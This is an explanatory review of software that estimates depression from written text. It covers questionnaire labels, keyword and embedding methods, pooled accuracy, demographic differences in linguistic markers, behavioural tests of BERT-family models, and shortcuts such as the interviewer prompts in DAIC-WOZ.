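# Detecting depression from written text: misleading keywords, peak passages and validation against expert ratings

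## How software scores depression from writing

Text-based depression scoring uses software to estimate from a person's writing whether they are depressed and how severely. The text may be a diary, a student essay, a series of social media posts or an interview transcript. The software produces a number or a yes/no label, which researchers compare with a measure they trust more, usually a questionnaire the writer filled in or a clinician's diagnosis. *Estimation of Depression Level from Text* (Milintsevich, 2024) recounts that linguists noticed some time ago that depressed people tend to write a little differently, with more negative words and more "I" and "me". Scoring text is appealing because clinical interviews are slow and scarce, and questionnaires depend on someone agreeing to complete them, while people already write for other reasons.

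### What a severity score counts

Depression severity is how strong a person's depressive symptoms are over a stated period. Much of the software learns to predict a person's total score on a self-report scale, so what its output means depends on what that scale counts.

The most common depression questionnaire is the Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. It has nine items, one for each symptom of major depression in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual: loss of interest, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of failure or worthlessness, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or suicide. On the printed form, such as Santa Clara County's *Patient Health Questionnaire PHQ 9* (2024), the person marks how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks. A problem that never occurred scores 0, one that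 occurred on several days scores 1, one present for more than half of the fortnight scores 2, and one present almost daily scores 3, so totals range from 0 to 27. By convention, 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, in *The PHQ-9*, tested the scale on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynecology clinics. A shorter version, the PHQ-8, drops the item on death and suicide and runs from 0 to 24.

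Each item measures how many of the past fourteen days a symptom was present, but not how bad it was at its worst. Someone who felt mildly low on thirteen of those days scores 3 for low mood, while someone who spent three days in despair and the rest in good spirits scores 1. A diary entry usually covers a single day, so strong language in it is evidence of how bad that day was, but only indirect evidence about the other thirteen.

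A total score also doesn't show which symptoms produced it. Two people who each have four symptoms nearly every day both score 12, even if one has poor sleep, tiredness, changed appetite and poor concentration, and the other has low mood, loss of interest, worthlessness and suicidal thoughts. A diagnosis requires at least one of the two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest, and only the second person has either. It also requires five symptoms in all, together with distress or impairment. As Milintsevich notes, close to 1,000 different combinations of symptoms meet the definition.

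The Beck Depression Inventory, second edition (BDI-II), has 21 groups of statements. In each group, the person picks the statement that best fits the past two weeks, including today. Statements are scored from 0 (symptom absent) to 3 (severe), giving a total between 0 and 63. The BDI-II covers many of the same symptoms as the PHQ-9 and adds others, such as pessimism, guilt, crying, irritability and loss of interest in sex. But it mostly grades the intensity of symptoms, while the PHQ-9 grades their frequency, so a person can rank high on one and middling on the other. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, a February 2026 review by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, excluded studies that relied on the BDI-II because differences in target population and sensitivity between scales make results hard to compare.

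### Three generations of method

An invented thirty-word diary entry will show how the methods differ: "Woke at four again. Work was fine, I suppose. My sister rang and I let it ring out because I couldn't face sounding cheerful. Everything takes me so long lately."

The oldest method counts words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionaries psychologists compiled by hand, computes the share of a text that falls into categories such as personal pronouns, negative emotion or the past tense. Other word lists give each entry a value; AFINN, for example, rates 2,477 English terms from minus five to plus five. A simple statistical model, often logistic regression, learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each count, and the weighted counts add up to a score. In the diary entry, five of the thirty words are first-person singular, a large share that would normally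 raise the score. A list of emotion words would count "fine" and "cheerful" as positive, which would lower it. A human reader would probably notice the early waking, the unanswered call and the slowness first, but these affect the score only if the relevant words are in a dictionary.

Fine-tuned language models replace the counts with embeddings. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and related models are first trained on large amounts of general text. They represent each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers, its embedding, which depends on the surrounding words. The model combines these into one embedding for the whole passage, *h*, and a final layer turns it into a prediction, *ŷ* = *hW* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training. Fine-tuning runs labelled texts through the model and adjusts *W*, *b* and usually the model's internal numbers until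 *ŷ* is close to the labels. In the diary entry, the embedding of "cheerful" now reflects the preceding "couldn't face sounding", so the word need not count as a sign of good mood. However, it is hard to tell what the score is based on, and it may reflect any feature that accompanied high labels in the training texts. Most of these models also accept only about 512 tokens at once, which is enough for the thirty-word diary entry but not for a long interview. Longer texts are split into chunks, and a pooling rule combines the results.

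Large language models can rate depression from a written instruction, without training on labelled diaries. In *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, Lee, Han and Woo (2026) gave Meta's LLaMA 3.1 an interview transcript and one question at a time, such as how much the participant expressed trouble sleeping, and had it return only a score from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Extremely"). Their 23 questions covered the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, five features of language and ten distorted habits of thought, such as catastrophizing. They then fitted a linear regression on 140 interviews to convert the 23 scores into a PHQ-8 total. The predictions differed from participants' own totals by an average of 2.91 points on 46 other interviews and 2.86 on 86 interviews from a related collection. These errors rose to 3.51 and 3.87 when one direct question about overall severity replaced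 the 23. Applied to the diary entry, the procedure would give separate scores for sleep, energy and low mood, so a reader could see which symptom drove the total. However, the questions concern how much a person *expresses* a symptom, and the regression has to convert that into days out of fourteen, for which the entry offers two faint clues, "again" and "lately".

### Case, severity and immediate risk

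Detecting depression, grading its severity and recognizing immediate danger are separate tasks, and most research has focused on detection. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues collected 129 results from 123 publications and found that 77.5% of them came from yes/no classification, typically with a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more counted as "depressed". Under that rule, people who score 10 and 27 get the same label, while someone who scores 9 gets the opposite one. A model trained on such labels may separate the two groups well but fail to rank the people within each group by severity.

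Models that predict a total have a different weakness. Their average error depends mostly on common scores, and severe scores are rare. Lee and colleagues drew their interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a public collection in which volunteers talk with Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. In its standard training portion of 107 interviews, by Milintsevich's count, 47 participants fall in the band for no symptoms and four in the severe band. A model could do badly on people like those four without raising its average error much. Even an average error of about three points matters when the bands are five points wide, because overestimating by three points moves three of the five scores in a band into the next one.

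Immediate suicide risk means risk tonight or this week. The PHQ-8 has no item on suicide for a model to learn from, and the PHQ-9 item covers the previous two weeks. Many people are depressed but few of them are in danger on a given day, so a model of immediate risk has to distinguish between depressed people who are in danger and those who are not. One study that Fisher and colleagues include used text messages from 33 people to try to distinguish their suicidal periods from periods of depression without suicidal thoughts or attempts, with an accuracy of 0.70. Even a perfect depression detector could not have made this distinction, because it would have flagged both.

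The task also determines which mistakes are tolerable. Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, scored 428 entries by 91 users of a Korean diary app with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. GPT-4 with a plain prompt caught every depressive entry but also flagged about 35% of the others. A GPT-3.5 model that the team had fine-tuned and instructed to reason step by step wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the non-depressive entries but missed 36% of the depressive ones. The fine-tuned model was much more accurate overall (0.902 against 0.713), but GPT-4 would still have been the better choice if the main concern was to avoid overlooking someone in trouble.

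### Texts and reference labels

Researchers have worked with diaries, essays, social media posts, text messages, emails, written exchanges with therapists and transcripts of spoken interviews. These texts differ most in whether anybody asked about mood. Ellie moves from small talk to questions about symptoms, so a DAIC-WOZ transcript contains answers about what the PHQ-8 covers. Diarists and people posting online write about whatever they like. Fisher and colleagues found pooled accuracies of 0.84 for structured clinical interviews, 0.75 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.70 for exchanges between patients and therapists. More than half of their 129 results came from DAIC-WOZ or its extensions, so one set of interviews in Los Angeles is the source of much of the evidence on scoring depression from text.

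The reference label is the score or diagnosis that a model learns to reproduce, or that researchers test it against. Of the credible labels, the total score on a self-report questionnaire is the easiest to collect. Clinicians supply others, either by diagnosing the person after an interview or by completing a rating scale such as the Hamilton. Some studies take diagnostic codes from medical records. Others have people read and judge the texts, which raises the separate problem of how far those readers agree. The weakest labels come from automatic rules applied to the text, based on a keyword, the output of a sentiment tool, or a phrase like "I have been diagnosed with depression". Social media research relies heavily on these labels. Milintsevich, drawing on an earlier survey, reports that of 20 accessible social media datasets on depression, only three were manually annotated and only one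 involved a clinical professional.

When the label comes from the text itself, a model can score well by reproducing the labelling rule. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on social media partly for this reason. The same problem can arise in more careful work. Shin and colleagues took their labels chiefly from the PHQ-9 and a scale of suicidal thinking, but a psychiatrist labelled entries without scores by reading the diary. The psychiatrist could also reclassify a later entry by a high scorer as not depressive if it contained a statement such as "I feel better". A model that responds to "I feel better" will agree with the label on those entries largely because the psychiatrist used the same kind of statement to assign it.

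### How accurate the scores are

Across 43 studies with 40,983 observations, Fisher and colleagues found a pooled accuracy of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.83). Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one group is much larger than the other. One of the studies used emails from 4,070 cancer patients, of whom 127 were depressed. Its model was 92.5% accurate but found only 13% of the depressed patients, while labelling every patient as not depressed would have been 97% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of depressed people correctly identified and the share of non-depressed people correctly identified. Only 16 studies reported enough to compute it, and their pooled value was 0.71, where random guessing gives 0.50. Fisher and colleagues attribute 98.4% of the observed variance in accuracy to real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.80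 is a poor guide to how accurate any particular tool will be.

Zhang and colleagues were stricter about labels, accepting only the PHQ-9 or a clinician's diagnosis, and they excluded models developed solely on public datasets. That left 15 models from 11 studies, with a pooled correlation of 0.605. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 37%. The diary writers in Shin's study had PHQ-9 totals with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so someone who guessed the group average for everybody would typically be off by that much. A prediction that correlates at 0.605 with the true totals would still typically be off by about 5.5 points, more than the width of a severity band.

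Even this reading is somewhat generous. The 15 models sorted people into two classes, and Zhang and colleagues calculated each correlation from how many depressed and non-depressed people the model classified correctly. The figure is therefore not direct evidence that any of the models can measure how severe depression is. For the eight models that used written text, the pooled correlation was 0.529, or 28% shared variance. The reviewers expect a future study to find a correlation between 0.14, which is close to useless, and 0.85. When a study had tried several models on the same data, both reviews kept the best-performing one, which raises the averages.

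The reviews conflict on whether newer methods do better. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.741 for models with embeddings and 0.514 for those with traditional features such as word counts. In Fisher and colleagues' larger collection, dictionary-based features had the highest accuracy, 0.86, though from only five studies, and traditional classifiers did as well as the BERT family. When they tested each factor by regression, only the type of text significantly predicted accuracy, and it accounted for under 14% of the differences. Neither review covers many prompted large language models, so what current ones can do remains unsettled.

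Models trained on clinicians' diagnoses reached 0.688, against 0.500 for those trained on self-report labels. Zhang and colleagues give a P value of .03 for the difference, although their conclusion describes it as not statistically significant. Cleaner labels from clinicians might explain the difference, but the two groups of models also differed in other ways. All seven self-report models worked on written text, while seven of the eight clinician-label models worked on transcribed speech, mostly from interviews. The clinician group also contained four of the five models that used embeddings. Several of its studies compared diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart than people scoring 9 and 11 on a questionnaire. Isolating the effect of the label would require training the same model on the same texts with each kind of label, and none of the 15 models comes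 from such a comparison.

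## Why depressive words are weak evidence of depression

Dictionary-based scoring did well in Fisher and colleagues' review, but we can infer very little about a writer from a single depressive word. A keyword cue is a word, such as "hopeless" or "insomnia", that a program treats as evidence of depression wherever it appears. A symptom is a state of the writer over time, and people who don't have the symptom can still use the word. Others can have the symptom for months without writing the word.

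### What a matching word leaves open

A word list would find a depressive term in each of the first six invented examples below, though none of those six writers reports being depressed now. It would find no such term in the seventh.

| Invented example | Matching term | What the writer reports |
|---|---|---|
| "I haven't felt depressed since I changed jobs." | depressed | The symptom is absent |
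| "The queue was so depressing I wanted to die." | depressing, die | Boredom |
| "I was suicidal at nineteen." | suicidal | A past episode |
| "My brother's depression is bad again, so I drive over most evenings." | depression | Another person's illness |
| "The form said 'hopeless'. I ticked 'not at all'." | hopeless | A quoted question and a denial |
| "'I am worthless,' Mara said, and walked down to the river." (from a short story) | worthless | Nothing about the writer |
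| "I haven't opened the curtains since the weekend before last. I eat standing up, when I eat." | none | Possible withdrawal and poor appetite, for more than a week |

Some false matches are still slightly informative. A past episode makes another more likely, and looking after a depressed brother is a strain, so a clinician would keep both in mind, but a simple count gives them the same weight as "I am depressed". Programmers can fix the easiest cases, such as by cancelling any term that follows "not", but that rule fails on "I'm not just sad, I'm desperate". The other cases depend on who is speaking and what time they are speaking about, which a list of words can't represent.

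In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 3,132 tweets for "depress" and its derivatives. Annotators had confidently judged half of the tweets depressed and half not. Such a word appeared in 73.2% of the depressed tweets and about 22% of the others. In roughly two thirds of these false matches, the writers were describing their own state of mind, so checking whom a tweet is about would remove only about a third of them.

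Half the tweets in this collection were labelled depressed, as were 77% of the tweets that contained a keyword. If only one tweet in ten were labelled depressed, the share among tweets with a keyword would fall to about 27%. Even that is probably too high, because the annotators also read the keywords and may have relied on them, and because Shao and colleagues kept only confident judgements, which left out many of the ambiguous tweets.

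### How LIWC turns a text into rates

LIWC reports each category as a share of all the words in a text, and one word can count toward several categories. *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) lists LIWC's first-person singular category as "I", "me", "my", "mine", "myself" and contractions such as "I'm". In short texts, trivial changes in wording can shift a category's rate a lot. Adding a sixth first-person singular word to the thirty-word diary entry would raise the rate from 16.7% to 19.4%, while adding one to a 1,000-word essay would change it by about 0.1 percentage points.

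The procedure also discards word order. As *Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities* (2026) points out, "I am sad" and "I am not sad" get similar scores for negative emotion. Adding "not" only lowers the proportion of negative emotion words from one in three to one in four.

### Reliable effects and single people

*Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review of 21 reviews on mood disorders, names greater use of first-person language as the most consistent finding about how depressed people write and speak. The usual explanation is that depression turns attention onto the self. But the effect is small. Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use*, pooled 21 correlations from 3,758 people, many of them unpublished, and found an overall correlation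 of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). A preregistered analysis of 4,754 people from six laboratories, *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019), found 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13). It found no effect in impersonal writing and none for possessives, so LIWC may be adding noise when it counts "my" and "mine".

Emotion words correlate with depression about as weakly as first-person pronouns do. Tølbøll's meta-analysis, which draws on fewer people, found correlations with depression severity of 0.12 for negative emotion words, −0.21 for positive ones and 0.19 for first-person pronouns. *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* found correlations with depression of 0.12 for negative emotion words and 0.08 for "I" words in 6,962 young people's conversations with a chat counselling service.

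Comparisons between depressed and healthy groups look stronger. Tølbøll found that depressed people averaged 0.44 standard deviations higher than healthy people in their use of first-person pronouns and 0.72 higher in their use of negative emotion words. If the rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would use first-person pronouns more than a randomly chosen healthy person about 62% of the time, and negative emotion words more about 70% of the time. The estimate for negative emotion words comes from six studies that show signs of publication bias.

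The evidence is weaker for a third group of markers, absolutist words such as "always" and "completely". The World Economic Forum's *People with depression use language differently* (2018) is the researchers' own account of a study of 64 mental health forums with over 6,400 members. Forum membership is only a rough measure of how depressed someone is, so the result is hard to compare with the correlations above.

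A correlation of 0.10 means very little for one person, since it corresponds to 1% of shared variation. For the diary writers in Shin's study, knowing how often each person wrote "I" would reduce the typical error in guessing their PHQ-9 scores from 6.8 points to 6.77. Among 100 people who use "I" more than the median, about 53 would also be above the median for depression, compared with 50 by chance. It takes thousands of participants to detect a difference that small, so an effect can be well established and still be almost no help in assessing one diarist.

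The weak signal may not be specific to depression. In the six-laboratory data, the link between "I" and depression shrank substantially when the researchers controlled for a general tendency toward negative emotion, but the link between "I" and negative emotion did not shrink substantially when they controlled for depression. *Notes from the Underground*, by Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues, found slightly higher correlations for neuroticism (0.15) and rumination (0.14) than for depression (0.10). *Head versus heart* found that 27 of the 31 LIWC categories that tracked loneliness on Facebook also tracked depression. A high score on these markers is almost as consistent with anxiety or loneliness as with depression.

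### Whose language the markers fit

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the Facebook posts of 868 Americans with their PHQ-9 totals, matching Black and White participants by age and gender. The more depressed White participants were, the more they used "I". Black participants used "I" more overall, but their use did not change with severity. Of 23 groups of negative words that correlated with depression in the whole sample, five, including those about worthlessness and despair, did so only among White participants.

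The difference also appeared in prediction. When a model was trained on White participants' posts, its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the PHQ-9 totals of other White participants and at 0.13 with those of Black participants. A model trained on Black participants' posts did no better for Black participants, at 0.13, and reached 0.20 for White participants. If Black participants had simply used different words for the same feelings, a model trained on their posts should have learned some of those words and predicted their scores better. Using BERT embeddings instead of word counts produced the same pattern.

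Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) objects that the result may be due to the use of Facebook posts, because people hide their feelings in public and those who face racism have more reason to. This would also explain why the model failed, since a model can't detect feelings that people never posted. Comparing private writing by Black and White people would help decide between these explanations.

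The link between first-person pronouns and depression also varies with language and topic. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between these pronouns and severity in Korean patients. All the patients had bipolar disorder, which may have masked an effect, but Korean speakers also routinely leave out "I" when the subject is clear. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* likewise found these pronouns unimportant, and notes that Chinese writers often drop the subject and sometimes use the first person to express closeness to the reader. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students with symptoms used more "I" words only when recalling a bad memory, but used more negative words for both good and bad memories. Negative words also seem to be a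 more consistent marker across languages, since *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* found more of them among depressed speakers in a sample from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia.

### Keywords inside neural models

A neural model processes words in context, so it could in principle avoid these errors, but training does not guarantee that it will. Sekulić and Strube (2020), in *Adapting Deep Learning Methods for Mental Health Prediction on Social Media*, trained a network to identify Reddit users who had reported a depression diagnosis, using posts from which the dataset's creators had removed talk of mental health. The network beat simpler classifiers, but the words it weighted most heavily included "I", "my", "bad" and "sleep", much the same vocabulary that word-count studies had identified.

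Context makes first-person pronouns somewhat better predictors of depression. In *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity*, Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023) used therapy messages from 94 clients who filled in the PHQ-9 every week, and predicted whether each total was 10 or more. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random depressed case above a random non-depressed one. Counting "I" words gave an AUC of 0.40, worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Embeddings of the same pronouns, which reflect the words around them, gave 0.64. That is still weak, especially as the same clients supplied both training and test messages. Only nine of the 94 clients were Black, too few to test De Freitas's suggestion.

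### The DECK tests

Researchers can examine a model's habits more directly by changing a text and watching the prediction. Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, built 23 such behavioural tests for depression, of three types:

- Two invariance tests swap "he" and "she". The model fails if its label changes.
- Four minimum functionality tests change the number of first-person pronouns. Three replace "I", "me" and "my" with third-person forms in non-depressed texts, and the model fails if it then predicts depression. The fourth makes the opposite replacement in depressed texts, and the model fails if it predicts no depression.
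- Seventeen directional tests append a sentence based on a PHQ-9 symptom. Nine add a symptom, such as "I feel hopeless about the future", and the model fails if its confidence in depression drops by more than 0.1. Eight add a denial, such as "I feel rested and full of energy", and the model fails if that confidence rises by more than 0.1.

Novikova and Shkaruta fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three collections. TWPhmDepr has 546 tweets, half about depression and half about other diseases. TWSelfDiag has 23,454 tweets, which count as depressed if their author had posted a statement of diagnosis. The third, DAIC-WOZ, was split into single utterances. Only RoBERTa beat chance on it, with an AUC of 0.51. RoBERTa's pass rates were as follows.

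| Change to the text (number of tests) | TWPhmDepr | TWSelfDiag | DAIC-WOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "he" and "she" (2) | 100% | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| Remove "I" from non-depressed texts (3) | 100% | 69–70% | 91–93% |
| Add "I" to depressed texts (1) | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Append a symptom (9) | 60–77% | 65–78% | 78–83% |
| Append a denial (8) | 61–72% | 66–80% | 67–100%, and one of 1% |

The directional tests are lenient, because a model fails only if its prediction moves the wrong way, and one that ignores the added sentence passes. Even so, adding "I want to kill myself" or "I wish I were dead" made RoBERTa markedly less confident of depression in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the collection. Adding "I love doing all my activities!" made BERT, trained on TWSelfDiag, markedly more confident of depression in 64% of cases. Before the tests, Novikova and Shkaruta had kept only the depressive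 sentences that most of the models classed as depressed in isolation, so the models could evidently react to a sentence alone and still mishandle it inside a longer text.

Averaged over the collections, all three models did worst on suicidal thoughts:

| Symptoms in the directional tests | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as hopelessness | 66.5% | 67.4% | 75.7% |
| Bodily, such as poor sleep | 69.6% | 68.8% | 72.2% |
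| Suicidal thoughts | 65.9% | 56.5% | 70.5% |

RoBERTa appears to do better on cognitive symptoms than on bodily ones, but this depends on one odd number. The published pass rate for "People say I keep a good pace" on DAIC-WOZ is 0.97%, while most other denials of symptoms in that dataset score close to 100%. If 0.97% is a mistake for 97%, RoBERTa's average for bodily symptoms rises to about 77%, which is higher than its average for cognitive symptoms.

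Novikova and Shkaruta also conclude that the models rely on how often "I" occurs, but their evidence doesn't show this. They base the conclusion on pass rates on the pronoun tests, which rose and fell with ordinary accuracy (a correlation of 0.72). A model that ignored pronouns would produce the same correlation, because it would keep its original predictions after the replacement and so pass about as often as it was originally right.

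They then added sentences from the tests the models had failed worst to the training texts and fine-tuned the models again. On collections the models had not trained on, the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are depressed with the share of depressed texts found, rose in every case. RoBERTa trained on DAIC-WOZ and tested on TWSelfDiag gained the most, rising from 11.8% to 65.7%. But about half of the tweets in TWSelfDiag are depressed, so a model that labelled every tweet depressed would score about 67%. The F1 scores alone don't show whether the extra sentences taught the model something about symptoms or merely made it predict depression more often.

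### Tests on large language models

Shao and colleagues tested five small language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and three that other researchers had tuned for mental health. The models were more likely than the annotators to label a tweet "depressed" when it contained a depression keyword, and "not depressed" when it didn't. Further training on pairs of correct and incorrect answers reduced this bias.

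*DepressionAgent* (2026) removes words instead of adding them. The system analyses YouTube vlogs using several prompted copies of Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video. One copy looks for signs of depression and another for harmless explanations. The system classified 92.4% of the videos correctly. Masking explicit depression words lowered this to 90.2%, and masking the whole sentences that contained them lowered it to 86.9%. With 885 videos available, these drops amount to about 20 and 49 additional errors. Most of the system's success therefore doesn't depend on the explicit words, although other words, such as mentions of tablets and a therapist, can still reveal the topic.

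Language models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. When a model answered the plain prompt correctly, it gave a different answer to the negated prompt only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, depending on the model. The prompts were not about depression, and judging "I am not depressed" is probably easier, so these figures are a reason to test for the error but don't show how often it occurs in depression detection. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) includes negated sentences in its tests of mental health models. It also found that ratings of depression severity correlated with human ratings at 0.82 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

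### Where a word list is good enough

Word lists can perform about as well as far larger models in some settings. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) used transcripts of routine primary care visits to identify depressed patients. It scored each method by the share of its flags that were correct, averaged over all levels of strictness. Logistic regression on LIWC word categories scored 0.500, close to the 0.510 of GPT-OSS, a large open-weight language model, and well above the 0.394 of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Some of the signal came from the doctors' words.

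On Ren's therapy messages, by contrast, the full set of LIWC categories did no better than guessing. A likely reason is that nearly all therapy clients write about distress, so words for it don't separate mild cases from severe ones. Many people see a family doctor about a knee or a cough, so any talk of sadness sets a patient apart. *DepressLLM* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In clinical interviews, phrases such as "difficulty sleeping" directly influenced the model's predictions. In a collection where each person told both happy and distressing stories, words like "happy" and "painful" were common whichever label the model predicted. Word lists seem to work best for telling whether a text is about low mood at all.

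Word lists also have practical advantages. They run on a phone without sending the diary anywhere, and anyone can see which term raised the score. They are also dependable for explicit disclosure. A search for "I want to kill myself" will find that sentence every time, whereas RoBERTa's confidence sometimes fell when the same words appeared. The search will also find song lyrics and jokes, but a reader can usually dismiss those quickly, so a match is a reasonable prompt for someone to read the text. The absence of a match is much less informative, since more than a quarter of the tweets that Shao's annotators judged depressed contained no form of "depress".

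## Shortcuts hidden in training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting the writer's depression. Unlike the weak evidence in a word such as "hopeless", it doesn't carry over to new writers. For example, a clinic's patients might type their diaries on tablets that insert curly apostrophes, while healthy volunteers type theirs at home on keyboards that insert straight ones. A model trained on both groups could separate them almost perfectly by the apostrophes without learning anything about mood.

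A keyword can also become a shortcut. Mentioning a therapist is modest evidence of depression in anyone's writing. But if researchers recruited every depressed writer through therapists and everyone else through a gym, the word would be nearly conclusive evidence in their data, and a model would learn to give it far too much weight for other writers.

### Why a held-out test misses them

Developers normally train a model on part of a dataset and report its accuracy on the rest. This reveals whether the model has merely memorized its training texts. But the held-out diaries come from the same tablets and home keyboards, so the model can still use the apostrophes to classify them correctly. Testing on more of these diaries would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but it would still be inflated.

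Researchers can find a shortcut by withholding the part of the input that should matter. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some language models did much better than chance without seeing the first sentence, so the wording of the second must have given away the label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same idea to a collection of fake news, using models that see only an article's metadata. It concludes that a benchmark needs scrutiny when such a model succeeds.

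Shortcuts differ from leakage, in which the same text appears in both the training and test data. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) warns that reposts and lightly altered copies make leakage a particular risk with social media. Deleting the duplicates removes leakage but not shortcuts such as the apostrophes.

### Questions that give the answer away

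DAIC-WOZ contains a shortcut in the interviewer's half of the conversation. Ellie, the animated interviewer, uses a fixed set of 191 prompts, from "uh huh" to questions about sleep. In their paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models on the participants' words alone and others on Ellie's words alone. They used Longformer, a relative of BERT that can read long documents, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which ignores word order and learns how strongly each word points to the depressed group.

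Longformer reached an F1 (averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups) of 0.84 on Ellie's words and 0.72 on the participants'. The GCN reached 0.88 and 0.85. When Burdisso and colleagues counted people as depressed only if both GCNs flagged them, the score rose to 0.90, at that time the highest for any text-only system on this dataset. But the evaluation set had only 35 interviews. The scores on Ellie's words and the participants' correspond to five and nine errors for Longformer and four and five for the GCN, while the combination made three. A lead of one interview means little, but it is remarkable that a model could do this well without using any of the participants' words.

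The words the GCN weighted most heavily were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they clustered in one stretch after the halfway point, where she asks about past mental health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 when given only the second half of Ellie's words and 0.60 when given only the first half.

For example, in one interview Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, and the participant says yes. She then asks how long ago, whether the participant still goes to therapy, and why they stopped. The GCN relied on four questions from this stretch and ignored the one about diagnosis, which Ellie can ask anyone. But "Do you still go to therapy now?" makes sense only if the person has been in therapy, so Ellie's questions in effect reveal the participant's "yes".

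A history of treatment is evidence of depression, and a clinician would take it into account, so this shortcut is less arbitrary than relying on an apostrophe. But the label in DAIC-WOZ is the PHQ-8 total, which covers only the past two weeks, and the participant in this example had not seen a therapist since their teens. The interviewer may ask the follow-up questions of someone who recovered years ago and not of someone who is severely depressed but has never sought help. A model that depends on these questions also could not use them on a diary, which has no interviewer.

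In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with interviews in which Ellie runs without a human operator. ANDROIDS consists of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom a clinician had diagnosed with depression, and its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. Neither collection includes a transcript of the interviewer, so the team produced transcripts with speech recognition software.

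| Interviews scored | Model | F1, participant's words only | F1, interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS, average of five splits | GCN | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | GCN | 0.59 | 0.62 |
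| E-DAIC, development set | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC, development set | GCN | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test set | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, Longformer did clearly better with the participants' words than with the interviewer's. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that processes words in context may be less prone to this shortcut, but on the E-DAIC test set the same kind of model did better with the interviewer's words. Small samples probably explain part of the inconsistency. The team used the development sets to choose the best version of each model, which inflates the development scores, and both GCNs' scores fell by 0.26 from the DAIC-WOZ development set to the test set. Burdisso's interviewer-only Longformer had also scored 0.84 on the same 35 development interviews where Watawana's scored 0.73. There is good evidence that the interviewer's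 words carry a usable signal, but in DAIC-WOZ it is unclear whether that signal is stronger than the one in the participants' words.

The effect is largest in ANDROIDS and also hardest to explain. The prompts that distinguish patients from controls (the comparison group without depression) concern family, the past week and work, and it isn't obvious why they would do so. The interviewers may have spoken differently to people they knew to be patients. Transcription may also have contributed, because the team treated all the audio outside the participants' speech as the interviewer's. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", a phrase that speech recognition software sometimes inserts during silence. The interviewer's transcript may therefore reflect the participant's pauses, and long pauses can be a real sign of depression.

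These findings affect a large share of the evidence, because so many studies use DAIC-WOZ or its extensions. Several teams have reported that adding the interviewer's questions as context improves accuracy, but Watawana and colleagues argue that these gains may come from the script. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) still trained a model on pairs of questions and answers from DAIC-WOZ. Gender may be another shortcut. In that paper's data, 27% of the women were depressed, compared with 19% of the men, so a model could improve its guesses slightly by working out the speaker's gender.

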